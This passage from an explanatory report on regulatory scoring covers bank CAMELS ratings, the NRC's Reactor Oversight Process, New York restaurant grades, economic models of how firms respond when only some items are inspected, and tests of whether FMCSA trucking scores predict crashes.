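- They would count findings from specialist reviews, such as those of money-laundering controls, only if the findings affected the bank's financial condition, posed a material financial risk or involved serious breaches of the law.

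Weak risk management would also no longer be enough for a composite rating of 4 if it posed no material financial risk and had not visibly harmed the bank's finances.

Banks had complained that the Management component counted for too much in their ratings. The Council's agencies studied ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that Management had been the most influential component, especially in recent years. They argue that examiners have marked banks down for faults in policies and paperwork that did not put anyone's money at risk. Research cited in the Federal Register notice found that banks lend less after a downgrade. The agencies also think that banks will spend less on compliance if they know more exactly what examiners will look at.

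The case against is that bad management often comes before bad finances. If nobody checks what a profitable bank's loan officers approve, its loans may still look fine for years. An examiner who has to show material financial risk before giving a 3 may have to wait until the bank is already in danger. Consumer Finance Monitor expects critics to say that supervision always involves judgments of quality, and that playing down weak management could make it less effective. The Council concedes that managers may neglect practices that no longer drive the rating, which is the familiar worry about checked items. It also concedes that the ratings could become less informative, but it considers this unlikely and expects the costs to be modest.

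Management influences the composite most, but whether it has too much influence depends on whether bad Management ratings predict failures less well than the other components do. The Council describes the expected effects only in words, and cites research in which the existing ratings predicted failures better than balance sheets alone. It does not test whether the narrower version would predict them as well.

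Comments closed on 17 August 2026. There was no sign of a final version by early December, so examiners still work under the 1996 framework.

### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the Reactor Oversight Process since 2000, when it replaced a system that critics called inconsistent and subjective. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialists from its regional offices. All plants get the same baseline inspections, in which inspectors sample areas such as fire protection, maintenance and emergency drills.

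Operators also send the NRC performance indicators every quarter, for example the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns. The NRC gives each indicator and each inspection finding a colour: Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. For a finding, the colour depends on how much it matters for safety, often estimated from the added risk of an accident. The colours then determine the plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix. The columns work like this, according to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

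| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | baseline inspections |
| 2 | any other White results | checks the operator's analysis of the cause and its repairs |
| 3 | one Yellow result | a deeper inspection, and a meeting with senior managers |
| 4 | several Yellow results or one Red | a broad inspection including safety culture, a letter recording the operator's commitments, and usually a meeting with the commissioners |
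| 5 | the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | a shutdown order |

The NRC scores reactors against an absolute standard, and few fall short of it. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC publishes the categories on its website but withholds some security details.

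A finding counts until the operator passes the follow-up inspection. Before May 2023, it also counted for at least four quarters. If an indicator goes White and returns to Green before the NRC has inspected the cause, the NRC opens a White finding to take its place. Unlike Larkin's record, a plant's therefore does not clear with time alone. The NRC also backdates findings to the start of the quarter in which inspectors first told the operator about the problem. Suppose a Yellow finding closes in February, inspectors report another problem in March, and the NRC rates it Yellow in June. Both findings count as open on 1 January, so the plant goes to Column 4 even though it fixed the first problem months earlier.

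The NRC has loosened much of this since 2025, under pressure from a 2024 law and a presidential order to reduce the burden on operators. In January 2026 the commissioners approved two changes to the matrix (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), which took effect in May. White findings that an operator identifies itself no longer count towards its column, which gives operators a reason to look for their own faults. Bevan and Hood's "saints", who are penalised under most scoring schemes, would gain from this rule. NRC staff estimate that about a fifth of White findings from 2015 to 2024 would have qualified.

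White results also no longer accumulate. Previously, three in one performance area would have put a plant in Column 3. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), the staff justify this by saying that each White finding is minor and that no plant had reached Column 3 this way since 2015. That record could mean the rule was useless, or that operators took more care after a second White result because they knew a third would put the plant in Column 3.

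The larger change is to the inspection sample. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the average. In the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff then proposed cutting baseline inspection at a typical plant by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. For example, inspectors would take 12 to 20 fire-protection samples instead of 16 to 24. They would also verify performance indicators during other inspections instead of under a separate procedure, because that procedure had found few errors. But operators may have reported accurately partly because they knew that someone would check.

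The commissioners approved the plan with changes in March 2026. They kept a team inspection of how operators find and fix their own problems, which staff had wanted to stop doing routinely, but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. Obadina and Siwy, in *Inspection Procedure Changes*, put it at 35 hours a year. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued that month, a 175-hour engineering inspection that staff wanted every year will also happen every three years. Together, these two changes cut roughly another 80 hours a year from the staff's total. The revised programme took effect on 1 July, according to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also stop leading security exercises, in which a mock enemy attacks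 the plant, and will watch operators run them instead.

NRC staff justify the cuts by the industry's record. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the scheme's first five years. These figures are better evidence than a fall in findings would be, since inspectors can find less just by looking less. But they don't show how much of the improvement depends on the inspections being cut. Staff acknowledge that they may miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of decline. They plan to complete a review of the effects in December 2028.

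The NRC has also raised the threshold for recording a finding. A mistake that caused an emergency shutdown will still go into a public report as at least a Green finding. A mistake that only might have made the plant less stable will count as minor and be left out of the report, though the operator must still fix it. An official formally dissented from the new screening rules, and the NRC has not published the dissent.

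The NRC also uses small findings to try to judge how well a plant is managed. If inspectors link at least 20 findings in a year to human performance, or 12 to the way a plant finds and fixes its problems, the NRC records a "theme" and watches for it to recur. With fewer Green findings on record, fewer plants will reach those counts even if nothing at the plants has changed. In January the commissioners asked staff to reconsider the thresholds.

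### Restaurants in New York City

New York City's health department has graded restaurants since 2010. Inspectors arrive unannounced and add points for each violation, so lower scores are better. A public health hazard, such as keeping food at the wrong temperature, adds at least 7 points. A critical violation, such as serving salad without washing it properly, adds at least 5, and a general violation, such as a badly sanitised utensil, adds at least 2. Worse cases of the same violation add more points.

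A restaurant with a score of 0 to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. One hazard and one critical violation, each scored at its minimum, total 12 points, which is still an A. Adding a general violation, also at its minimum, raises the score to 14, which is in the B range.

A restaurant that scores 13 or less on the first visit gets an A immediately. Otherwise, inspectors make a second unannounced visit, usually within weeks, and that score sets the grade. If that grade is a B or C, the owner can post a "Grade Pending" card until a city tribunal has heard the case.

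The second visit gives a restaurant time to clean up and another chance to score well by luck. A restaurant that would score in the A range on 40% of days gets an A 64% of the time even if its owner changes nothing, since it fails only if both visits fall on bad days (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%). If the warning leads the owner to clean up until 80% of days are good, the chance of an A rises to 88%. Diners may benefit if the cleaning lasts. If it lasts only until the inspector has gone, the A reflects a few weeks of extra care.

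The grade stays up until the next round of inspections, which comes after about a year for a restaurant that got its A on the first visit and after as little as three months for one that scored 28 or more. The department can close a restaurant at once if it finds a hazard that staff cannot correct on the spot. It publishes inspection results online, including first-visit scores, but a customer at the door sees only the letter.

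### The five schemes compared

| Scheme | What inspectors sample | Relative or absolute | What a bad score triggers | Who sees the score | How long findings count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking companies (FMCSA) | drivers and vehicles at roadside stops; company records in investigations | relative to similar carriers, apart from alerts for serious violations | warning letter, more roadside inspections, investigation | enforcement staff and the carrier; the public sees most bus company percentiles | 24 months, with more weight on recent ones; 12 months for violations found in investigations |
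| Nursing homes (five stars) | care of about a fifth of residents, up to 35 | inspections relative within the state; staffing and quality against national cut-offs, some of which rise as homes improve | the worst inspection records can bring extra inspections and loss of public funding; fewer than three stars closes off some referrals | everyone | last two standard inspections; up to three years for complaints |
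| Banks (CAMELS) | loan files and controls, chosen mostly for risk | absolute, by examiners' judgment | limits on expansion, higher insurance premiums, formal enforcement | regulators and the bank's directors and senior managers | until examiners change the rating, usually after 12 to 18 months |
| Reactors (Reactor Oversight Process) | equipment, maintenance, drills and records | absolute | deeper inspections, and at worst a shutdown order | everyone, except for some security details | until the plant passes a follow-up inspection |
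| New York City restaurants | the premises and food handling on one or two days | absolute | second visit, then a posted B or C and more frequent inspections | everyone | until the next round, about three months to a year later |

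## What theory predicts when only some items are checked

All five schemes leave much of a firm's work unchecked, and the firm often knows which parts. Economists have modelled how a firm would then divide its effort. The models show which few quantities affect the answer, such as how much time one safety task takes from another, and the direction of each effect, but the values of these quantities have to come from data.

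### Two tasks, one of them checked

The standard model is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. In the model, teachers can do both.

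A simplified version fits Calder Coatings, the invented paint factory. Its managers divide their effort between machine guards, which the inspector checks, and ventilation filters, which she does not. Effort on guards is e1 and effort on filters is e2.

- Calder gains w from each unit of effort on either task, even if nobody checks, because sick workers cost money and the managers would rather not hurt anyone.
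- It gains an extra b from each unit of effort on guards, because guards improve its score.
- Effort costs ½(e1² + e2²) + g × e1 × e2. The squares make each extra unit on a task cost more than the last. If g is above zero, the tasks compete, for example because the same crew does both.

Calder adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

guards: w + b = e1 + g × e2

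filters: w = e2 + g × e1

The filters equation gives e2 = w − g × e1. Putting that into the guards equation and rearranging gives both efforts:

e1 = w ÷ (1 + g) + b ÷ (1 − g²)

e2 = w ÷ (1 + g) − g × b ÷ (1 − g²)

Without a score, b is zero and Calder works equally hard on both. The score adds b ÷ (1 − g²) to the guards and takes g times that amount away from the filters. With w = 1 and g = 0.5, the efforts are:

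| Score reward b | Guards | Filters | Total | Guards × filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

### When the trade is worth making

Raising b from 0 to 0.5 increases Calder's total effort by a quarter and halves its effort on filters. This makes the factory safer if harm depends on total effort, but half as safe if harm depends on the item that gets the least effort. Calder is closer to the first case, because crushed hands and solvent poisoning are separate injuries that add up. A reactor's backup cooling is closer to the second, because a well-maintained pump is useless if nobody has maintained the generator that powers it.

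The last column covers an intermediate case, where each task makes the other more useful. Here a small reward helps, but a reward of 0.5 leaves Calder exactly where it started.

Tasks also differ in how much harm they prevent. Suppose harm adds up across tasks, but a unit of effort on filters prevents more of it than a unit on guards. The score takes away g units of filter work for every unit of guard work it adds, so it still reduces harm if a unit of guard work prevents more than g times as much harm as a unit of filter work. If g is 0.5, guard work must be more than half as useful as filter work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward gives the same threshold, below which the best reward for the checked task is negative. Regulators can therefore do some good by checking the second most important task.

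Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result is much less encouraging. A homeowner wants a contractor to be careful and to finish on time, but can measure only the finishing date. They assume that each hour spent on one goal takes an hour away from the other (g = 1 in the simplified version), and that the job is worthless if the contractor takes no care. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all effort away from careful work, so the best contract is a flat fee. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include punctuality bonuses, while commercial building contracts, where buyers can specify quality more easily, often do.

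For a regulator, the equivalent of the flat fee would be not to score at all. This makes sense only if firms do decent work unprompted. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, which w represents here. If w is zero, Calder would not clean its filters even without scoring, so scoring its guards does no harm. Scoring therefore does the most damage among firms that would take the most care without it.

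The sign of g also matters. Defenders of scoring say that a safety officer hired because of the guards will notice the fumes too, which would make g negative. At g = −0.5, raising b from 0 to 0.5 lifts effort on guards from 2.00 to 2.67 and effort on filters from 2.00 to 2.33. The two rival claims about scoring therefore differ largely over the sign of g, which may vary by industry.

A firm can change g by how it organises work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewards for the first set do not pull anyone away from the second. If Calder had a separate ventilation crew with its own budget, a tougher score on guards would have little effect on the filters. However, regulators rarely design a firm's jobs.

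### Announcing the checked items or keeping them secret

Bevan and Hood, citing Holmstrom and Milgrom, conclude that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones avoids serious distortion.

One remedy is not to tell the firm which items will be checked. If Calder knew that the inspector would toss a coin to choose between checking guards and checking filters, each would carry half the reward. With b at 0.5, Calder would put 0.83 into each. The total is still 1.67, but neither task is neglected. This works only for tasks that an inspector could check.

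Secrecy can also reduce compliance. Suppose each of Calder's ten rules costs $3,000 a year to keep, the inspector has time to check three, and each broken rule she finds costs the firm $8,000. If she secretly picks three at random, each rule has a 30% chance of being checked, so breaking it costs $2,400 on average and Calder breaks all ten. If she announces the three, Calder keeps those three. With a $12,000 penalty, breaking a rule under the random draw costs $3,600 on average, so Calder keeps all ten, while an announcement would still get it to keep only three. The random draw becomes the better choice once the penalty passes $10,000.

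Lazear (2006) argues in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* that, as a general rule, incentives should be more concentrated for people who find it harder to act. Pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the test covers, while able pupils learn more under a vaguer standard. Similarly, at the $8,000 penalty, a well-run factory that could keep each rule for $1,000 would keep all ten under a random draw, but only the three announced if the regulator named them in advance. If the regulator has to treat well-run factories and factories like Calder alike, a random draw leads to more rules being kept when more than 30% of factories are well run. This comparison counts all rules equally. If breaking three of the ten causes most of the injuries, announcing those three looks much better.

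A third option for police is to enforce heavily in unpredictable bursts. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that such bursts can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. The logic is close to Lazear's, since enforcement spread thinly may deter nobody.

A regulator could also publish the list of checked items but hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an agent that knows better than its overseer which of two tasks takes less effort. If the weights are public, the agent puts too much of its effort into the easier task. They cite American law schools, which knew how U.S. News weighted its rankings and admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores. If the overseer instead commits to choosing at random between two sets of weights,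 a cautious agent protects itself by spreading its effort across both tasks.

Hiding the weights exposes the agent to more risk. Ederer and colleagues find that disclosing them works better if the agent has no private knowledge of its costs, doesn't mind risk much, or if the overseer has little need for balanced effort. A company that can easily absorb a bad score is probably less cautious than a family firm, so hidden weights would do less to balance its effort.

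### Unpredictable visits

An inspector has to choose when to visit as well as which rules to check. She would rather not visit a firm that is complying, and the firm would rather break the rules on a day when nobody comes. If she always comes in March, the firm will comply only in March. If the firm always complied, she would stop coming, and it would then have no reason to comply. Either side could exploit a fixed plan by the other, so both have to act unpredictably.

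In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of visits and a firm that can count them. Suppose she has one visit to make in 12 months, a visit always exposes a violation in progress, and the penalty equals what the firm would gain from an undetected violation. His formula gives a 1 in 13 chance of a visit in January. If she has not yet visited, the chance is 1 in 12 in February and keeps rising, to 1 in 3 in November. At the start of the year, each month from January to November is equally likely to be the month of the visit.

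If the inspector can commit to that schedule in advance, the firm obeys the rules until she visits, then can do as it likes until the year ends. The probability that she comes before December and leaves such a gap is 11/13. A nursing home that has just had its standard inspection is in a similar position, although a complaint could bring inspectors back. Keeping some chance of a second visit solves this problem.

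Bevan and Hood argue that a regulator can publish how it makes a random draw, and reveal the result afterwards, without saying in advance who is next. They compare this to speed cameras, whose locations drivers can find out without knowing which are switched on. This openness may help if random selection sounds unfair to firms.

### What a small sample can miss

Suppose that one repair record in 1,000 shows that someone worked on a machine without cutting the power. An inspector who reads 60 records at random has a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) of finding no such record. She would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Small samples are therefore a poor way to detect rare faults with terrible consequences, even at an honest firm.

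She also learns less than she might think from a clean sample. If 4.9% of all the records were faulty, a random sample of 60 would still have no faults about 5% of the time. So after 60 clean records, she can be fairly confident only that the true fault rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean records gives the approximate upper limit.

Small samples also put firms on the wrong side of a threshold. The next table gives the chance that an inspector finds violations in at least 30% of the items she checks, depending on how common violations really are.

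| True violation rate | Crosses the line with 10 checks | Crosses the line with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | almost never |
| 15% | 18% | almost never |
| 20% | 32% | 1% |
| 25% | 47% | 15% |
| 30% | 62% | 54% |
| 40% | 83% | 99% |
| 60% | 99% | almost always |

With ten checks, a factory with a true rate of 20% gets an undeserved warning about a third of the time, and a factory with a true rate of 40% avoids a deserved warning on about one visit in six. Over five separate inspections, the 20% factory has an 86% chance of at least one warning.

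Luck also makes warnings look more effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 factories all have a true rate of 20% and get ten checks each. About 320 will cross the warning threshold. At the next inspection, about two-thirds of those 320 will pass even if they have changed nothing, and the regulator may conclude that its warnings worked.

Sample size also matters because smaller samples give noisier measures. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewards should be weaker when the measure is noisier, because strong rewards on a noisy measure mostly expose people to luck. A regulator that can make only ten checks should therefore be slower to impose heavy consequences than one that makes 100.

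### Just above the line, just below it and far away

The same table shows where a threshold gives firms a reason to improve. With ten checks, a factory that cuts its violation rate from 20% to 15% lowers its chance of a warning by 14 percentage points. A factory that cuts its rate from 60% to 40% improves four times as much but lowers its chance by only 16 points, and with 100 checks it lowers its chance by almost nothing. The worst firms may reasonably give up unless the regulator adds further thresholds for them, as the NRC does with its columns.

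Firms on the good side of the threshold have little incentive to improve. With 100 checks, for example, a factory at 20% is already almost safe from a warning. Larger samples treat firms more fairly, but they also make it easier for a good firm to judge how far it can let its standards slip. Bevan and Hood describe this threshold effect, and add that such a target can punish an excellent organisation for a few failures while rewarding mediocre ones just inside it.

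A regulator could respond by basing each firm's target on its own past results, but this creates a ratchet effect, in which firms hold back to avoid a higher target next time. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark about Soviet factories that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They point out that individual targets reduce slacking by firms that already meet the standard but worsen the ratchet effect, and that a common target does the reverse.

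Ranking firms against each other avoids some of this. No firm knows exactly where the line will fall, so none can safely stop just inside it. In a large group, one firm's good year barely moves the line it will face next time. But firms far from the line still have little reason to try. Ranking also magnifies luck when firms are alike. If the regulator acted on the lowest-scoring fifth of those 1,000 identical factories, it would pick 200 that were no worse than the rest.

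Crossing the line often brings more inspections, which changes a firm's calculation. The economist Harrington modelled this in 1988 with two groups of firms. Firms in the lenient group face rare inspections and low fines, while those in the strict group face more frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group, and a clean inspection there gives it a chance to move back. Firms for which compliance is cheap always comply, and those for which it is very expensive never do. Firms in between break the rules in the lenient group and obey them in the strict one until they get out. A firm's good standing can therefore mean that it currently has little reason to comply.

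Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this with 114 students playing for money. In one version, complying cost 200 points a round. In the strict group, the chance of an inspection was 50% and the fine was 300, so cheating cost 150 on average, less than complying. But a player who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of moving to the lenient group. By their formulas, a player in the strict group who always cheats expects to lose 1,500 points in the long run, while one who complies until moved to the lenient group and then cheats expects to lose about 877. Theory therefore predicts no compliance in the lenient group and full compliance in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one, a difference in the predicted direction but far smaller than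 predicted.

If mid-cost firms cheat in the lenient group anyway, the threat of a transfer is not deterring them. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator would need fewer inspections if it moved firms into the strict group at random and released them only after a clean inspection. A chance of release also matters because inspectors can make mistakes. In a model Cason and Gangadharan describe, adding a third group that no firm can ever leave sharply reduces violations if inspectors make no mistakes. If they sometimes wrongly accuse a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect them all every time.

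### Where Goodhart's law fits

The two-task model also shows when Goodhart's law would hold, meaning that a score would stop being a good guide. Suppose factories differ only in w, how much they care when no one is checking. Before scoring starts, each factory puts equal effort into guards and filters, so its effort on guards shows exactly how much it puts into filters.

Now the regulator rewards guards equally at every factory. If the tasks compete, every factory's guards improve and its filters get dirtier. But as long as every factory still puts some effort into its filters, the changes are the same size everywhere, so the factory with the best guards still has the best filters. A test would therefore find that the score predicts harm, even if every factory had become more dangerous.

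The ranking becomes unreliable when firms differ in how much they care about the score. If Calder ignores its score, its efforts stay at 0.67 on each task. A rival factory that cares less about safety (w = 0.7) but a lot about its score (b = 0.5) puts 1.13 into guards and 0.13 into filters. The rival scores far better, although it does less in total and almost nothing about the fumes.

Bevan and Hood use the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, to show how someone might evade a known threshold. Shipman killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Analysts later showed that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think the monitoring would probably have failed if he had known the threshold, because he would have kept deaths below it.

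The law is a tendency, and some measures remain more reliable under pressure than others. According to LSE, Bevan's university, his research found that targets backed by sanctions can work when they accurately measure what matters and are hard to manipulate. Where they are only proxies, as in policing, the pressure to meet them can make performance worse.

### What data could show

These models lead to predictions that researchers can check against records of inspections and harm. Each one could fail if its assumption is wrong.

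| Prediction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Unchecked items get worse as the stakes on checked items rise. | The tasks compete for the same people or money, and firms did some of the unchecked work unprompted. If the tasks support each other, unchecked items improve. |
| Compliance rises before a predictable visit and falls after it. | Firms can guess or count visits, and can switch compliance on and off cheaply. A guard is easy to remove, but a trained worker stays trained. |
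| Secret checks beat announced ones where penalties are large compared with the cost of complying. | Firms know roughly how likely a check is, and weigh it against the cost. |
| Results bunch just inside a threshold, and firms near the line change most. | Firms can estimate their own score and control it closely, either by real effort or by altering reports. |
| Many firms that cross the line do better next time without having changed. | The sample is small enough for luck to matter. No assumption about motives is needed. |
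| A score predicts harm less well once it carries penalties. | Firms differ in how strongly they respond to the score. |

The prediction about unchecked items matters most and is the hardest to test, because inspectors collect no data on them. Researchers have to look for the effect in outcomes that inspectors do not score, such as hospital admissions, crashes or insurance claims. These outcomes could improve even if firms shifted effort from unchecked to checked items, as long as the checked items improved by more than the others got worse.

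## Do the scores predict harm?

Researchers validate a score by picking a past date, working out each firm's score on that date, and counting the crashes, deaths or failures that followed. Regulators already hold most of the data, so they can run this test without new inspections.

A score can predict harm without making anyone safer, because careful firms may simply score better. A scheme that works can also make its score look like a poorer predictor. If warnings lead badly scored factories to prevent injuries, the gap between them and the rest shrinks. Gaming can also weaken prediction when some firms chase the score much harder than others. A test from a scheme's early years may therefore overstate how well the same score predicts harm ten years later, and the only way to find out is to run the test again.

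### Trucking companies

FMCSA's *The Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014) recalculated carriers' scores as of January 2011 and counted their crashes over the next 18 months. Of about 498,000 active carriers, it included the 278,318 that were active in both periods and had reported plausible fleet data. Carriers with an alert in at least one category had 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79% more than the 2.69 for the rest. The rate rose with the number of alerts, from 4.26 for carriers with one to 7.17 for carriers with five or more.

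The 79% figure depends on the comparison group. The flagged carriers had a crash rate 41% above the average for all carriers in the test, which was 3.43. Carriers without any alert still had 51% of the crashes, because they ran about two-thirds of the vehicles. The rates are per vehicle, not per mile, so fleets that drive more miles per truck will tend to look worse.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran a similar test on slightly older data in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014). GAO scored about 315,000 carriers as of December 2009 and followed them, also for 18 months. The table gives both sets of results by category.

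| Category | Flagged carriers' crash rate against the national average (FMCSA) | Crashes per 100 vehicles, carriers above the threshold (GAO) | Crashes per 100 vehicles, carriers below it (GAO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | +93% | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Crash Indicator | +85% | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | +83% | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Vehicle Maintenance | +65% | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | +34% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
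| Hazardous Materials Compliance | +31% | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Driver Fitness | −9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The first four categories predict crashes in both tests. Carriers with bad Driver Fitness records, which cover licences and medical certificates, crashed less than others in both. Fleet size may explain part of this. Carriers with a Driver Fitness alert had 64 vehicles on average, against 20 for those with an Unsafe Driving alert, and large fleets have fewer crashes per vehicle. FMCSA did find the expected link between Driver Fitness and crashes among for-hire tractor-trailer fleets. It defends the hazardous-materials category by saying its rules are meant to make crashes less harmful, not less frequent.

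Inspectors find drug and alcohol violations in only 0.1% of driver inspections, according to FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022), so the results for that category are unstable. A 2012 study by the trucking industry's research institute, reported in Heavy Duty Trucking, found that higher scores in this category and in Driver Fitness were associated with lower crash risk. FMCSA cites the same study in support of its scores, because carriers with alerts had higher crash rates than carriers without them in four of the five categories tested.

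There is little sign that the scores have become worse predictors. When FMCSA scored carriers on data up to September 2018 and followed them for two years, flagged carriers had 7.08 crashes per 100 vehicles, 42% more than the national rate of 5.00. The difference in the first test was almost the same, at 41%. A 2018 update did put the gap between flagged and unflagged carriers at 61% instead of 79%, according to FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023). The newest crashes in any of these tests date from September 2020. When FMCSA reissued its methodology in June 2026, it still quoted the 79% figure and supported it with studies from 2011 and 2012.

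### Rare violations and small carriers

GAO accepted that flagged carriers crash more as a group. It doubted that the scores could pick out individual carriers, and gave two reasons.

The first was that carriers break most of the rules too rarely for anyone to test whether violations are linked to crashes. For 593 of the 754 rules, GAO found that fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation in two years. Only 13 rules had some association with crashes in at least half of GAO's tests, and only two had a substantial and reliable one in all of them. FMCSA deals with rare violations by grouping them with similar ones, but GAO objected that a link across a whole group does not establish a link for any one carrier. Some of the 593 rules may still matter a great deal, since failing to find a link for a rare violation is not evidence that it is harmless.

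The second was that most carriers are too small to score reliably. About two-thirds of those GAO studied ran fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors seldom stop them. One extra violation raises the violation rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a carrier with 100. Nearly all the one-truck carriers that received an Unsafe Driving score were over the threshold. FMCSA answered that this is to be expected, since a one-truck carrier gets a score only after several violations. GAO replied that a single violation, however minor, can move such a carrier from having no score to being a priority for intervention.

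GAO then tried a stricter rule, which scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category, and did away with peer groups:

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with at least one score | 28% | 14% |
| Carriers identified as high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share of those that later crashed | 39% | 67% |
| Their share of all crashes | 10.5% | 19.1% |
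| Their crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The jump from 39% to 67% reflects the fact that GAO's method flags bigger carriers, whose trucks are no more dangerous. At about 8.3 crashes per 100 vehicles, a carrier with two trucks has a 15% chance of crashing in 18 months, while a carrier with 50 trucks is almost certain to crash. FMCSA compared the two crash rates in its reply of April 2014. GAO's stronger argument is that its list sends investigators to carriers with more crashes, nearly four on average against fewer than two on FMCSA's list, although bigger carriers also take longer to investigate.

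FMCSA's broader defence, in its *Analysis, Research, and Technology Forum* (2015), was that it never meant the scores to predict an individual company's crashes, only to find groups with higher crash rates. Later that year it told Congress that its data were "clearly sufficient" and that the system identifies the companies involved in 90% of crashes, according to Cullen (2015), *FMCSA Defends Crash Data as ‘Clearly Sufficient’*. Flagged carriers had only 49% of the crashes in the 2014 test, so the 90% figure probably covers every company with enough data to assess. A group average is good enough for deciding who gets a warning letter, but insurers and shippers also use the scores, and a group average is much weaker support for judging one small carrier.

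### The dispute over item response theory

The review that Congress ordered in 2015 largely sided with FMCSA. In *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a National Academies panel called the scoring method "defensible" but found many details ad hoc and based on insufficiently tested expert judgment. The panel agreed that predicting individual carriers' crashes was not productive, because small carriers seldom crash and the agency's database omits many causes of crashes. It thought the scores should instead identify carriers that neglect safe practices, and explained that such scores can count violations with no proven link to crashes. This answers GAO's complaint about rare violations, but it also makes it harder to use crash data to show that a checked item does not belong in the score.

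The panel's main recommendation was to replace the arithmetic with item response theory, a method for scoring tests. A violation plays the part of a test question, and the carrier's safety level plays the part of the pupil's ability, which nobody can observe directly. In the National Academies model, each violation has two properties: how common it is, and how well it separates safe carriers from unsafe ones. In simplified form:

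log-odds of a violation = how common it is − (how telling it is × the carrier's safety level)

Suppose an average carrier has a 5% chance of a given violation at each inspection. If the violation is strongly related to safety, with a weight of 1, a carrier one standard deviation safer than average has a 1.9% chance and a carrier one standard deviation less safe has a 12.5% chance. If the weight is 0.1, the chances are 4.5% and 5.5%, so inspectors learn almost nothing about a carrier's safety from finding the violation.

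A computer estimates the weights and the safety levels together. The starting weights come from expert opinion, and the data gradually override them. The model also gives a range for each carrier's safety level, which would be wide for Larkin Haulage with five inspections and narrow for a carrier with 500. The panel also wanted to account for how often a carrier gets inspected given where it operates, which would help with the industry's complaint about strict states.

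The model does not use crashes to weight violations. It gives a violation a high weight when carriers with that violation also tend to have others. That works if badly run carriers break rules of every kind and also crash more, as FMCSA believes. But the model would also give weight to paperwork faults that merely tend to occur together. The panel told FMCSA to test, before adopting the model, whether its scores predict crashes better. Sedransk, in *About item response theory models and how they work*, answered that question with "it depends", because the data are complex and carriers differ so much.

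FMCSA built the model and turned it down in 2023. FMCSA gave five reasons:

- The model mostly picked out small carriers with few inspections and little time on the road. When FMCSA applied its existing peer groups and data minimums, the results were similar to the current system's.
- It did not adjust for mileage or fleet size in Unsafe Driving, so the carriers it flagged there had much lower crash rates than those the current system flagged.
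- Most carriers and members of the public would not understand it.
- A carrier could not work out its own result, or see which violations had hurt it.
- It took four weeks to run, against two days for the current system.

The running time is a serious problem for scores that the agency updates monthly, though more computing power might solve it. The objection about mileage seems to apply more to FMCSA's version than to the method, since the panel's design included each carrier's exposure when estimating how often inspectors stop that carrier. The complaint about transparency is fair, but it also applies to the current scores, since Larkin's percentile already depends on its peers.

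The two methods agreed once they used the same rules about data. FMCSA likewise found little difference when it tested simpler weights. With the crash category left out, carriers flagged when every violation counted equally had 6.71 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 6.95 for carriers flagged under the planned two-level weights. The agency also tried weights from regression and from item response theory, but chose the two-level scale. So better statistics would probably not have helped FMCSA much, but inspecting small carriers more often might.

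### Banks

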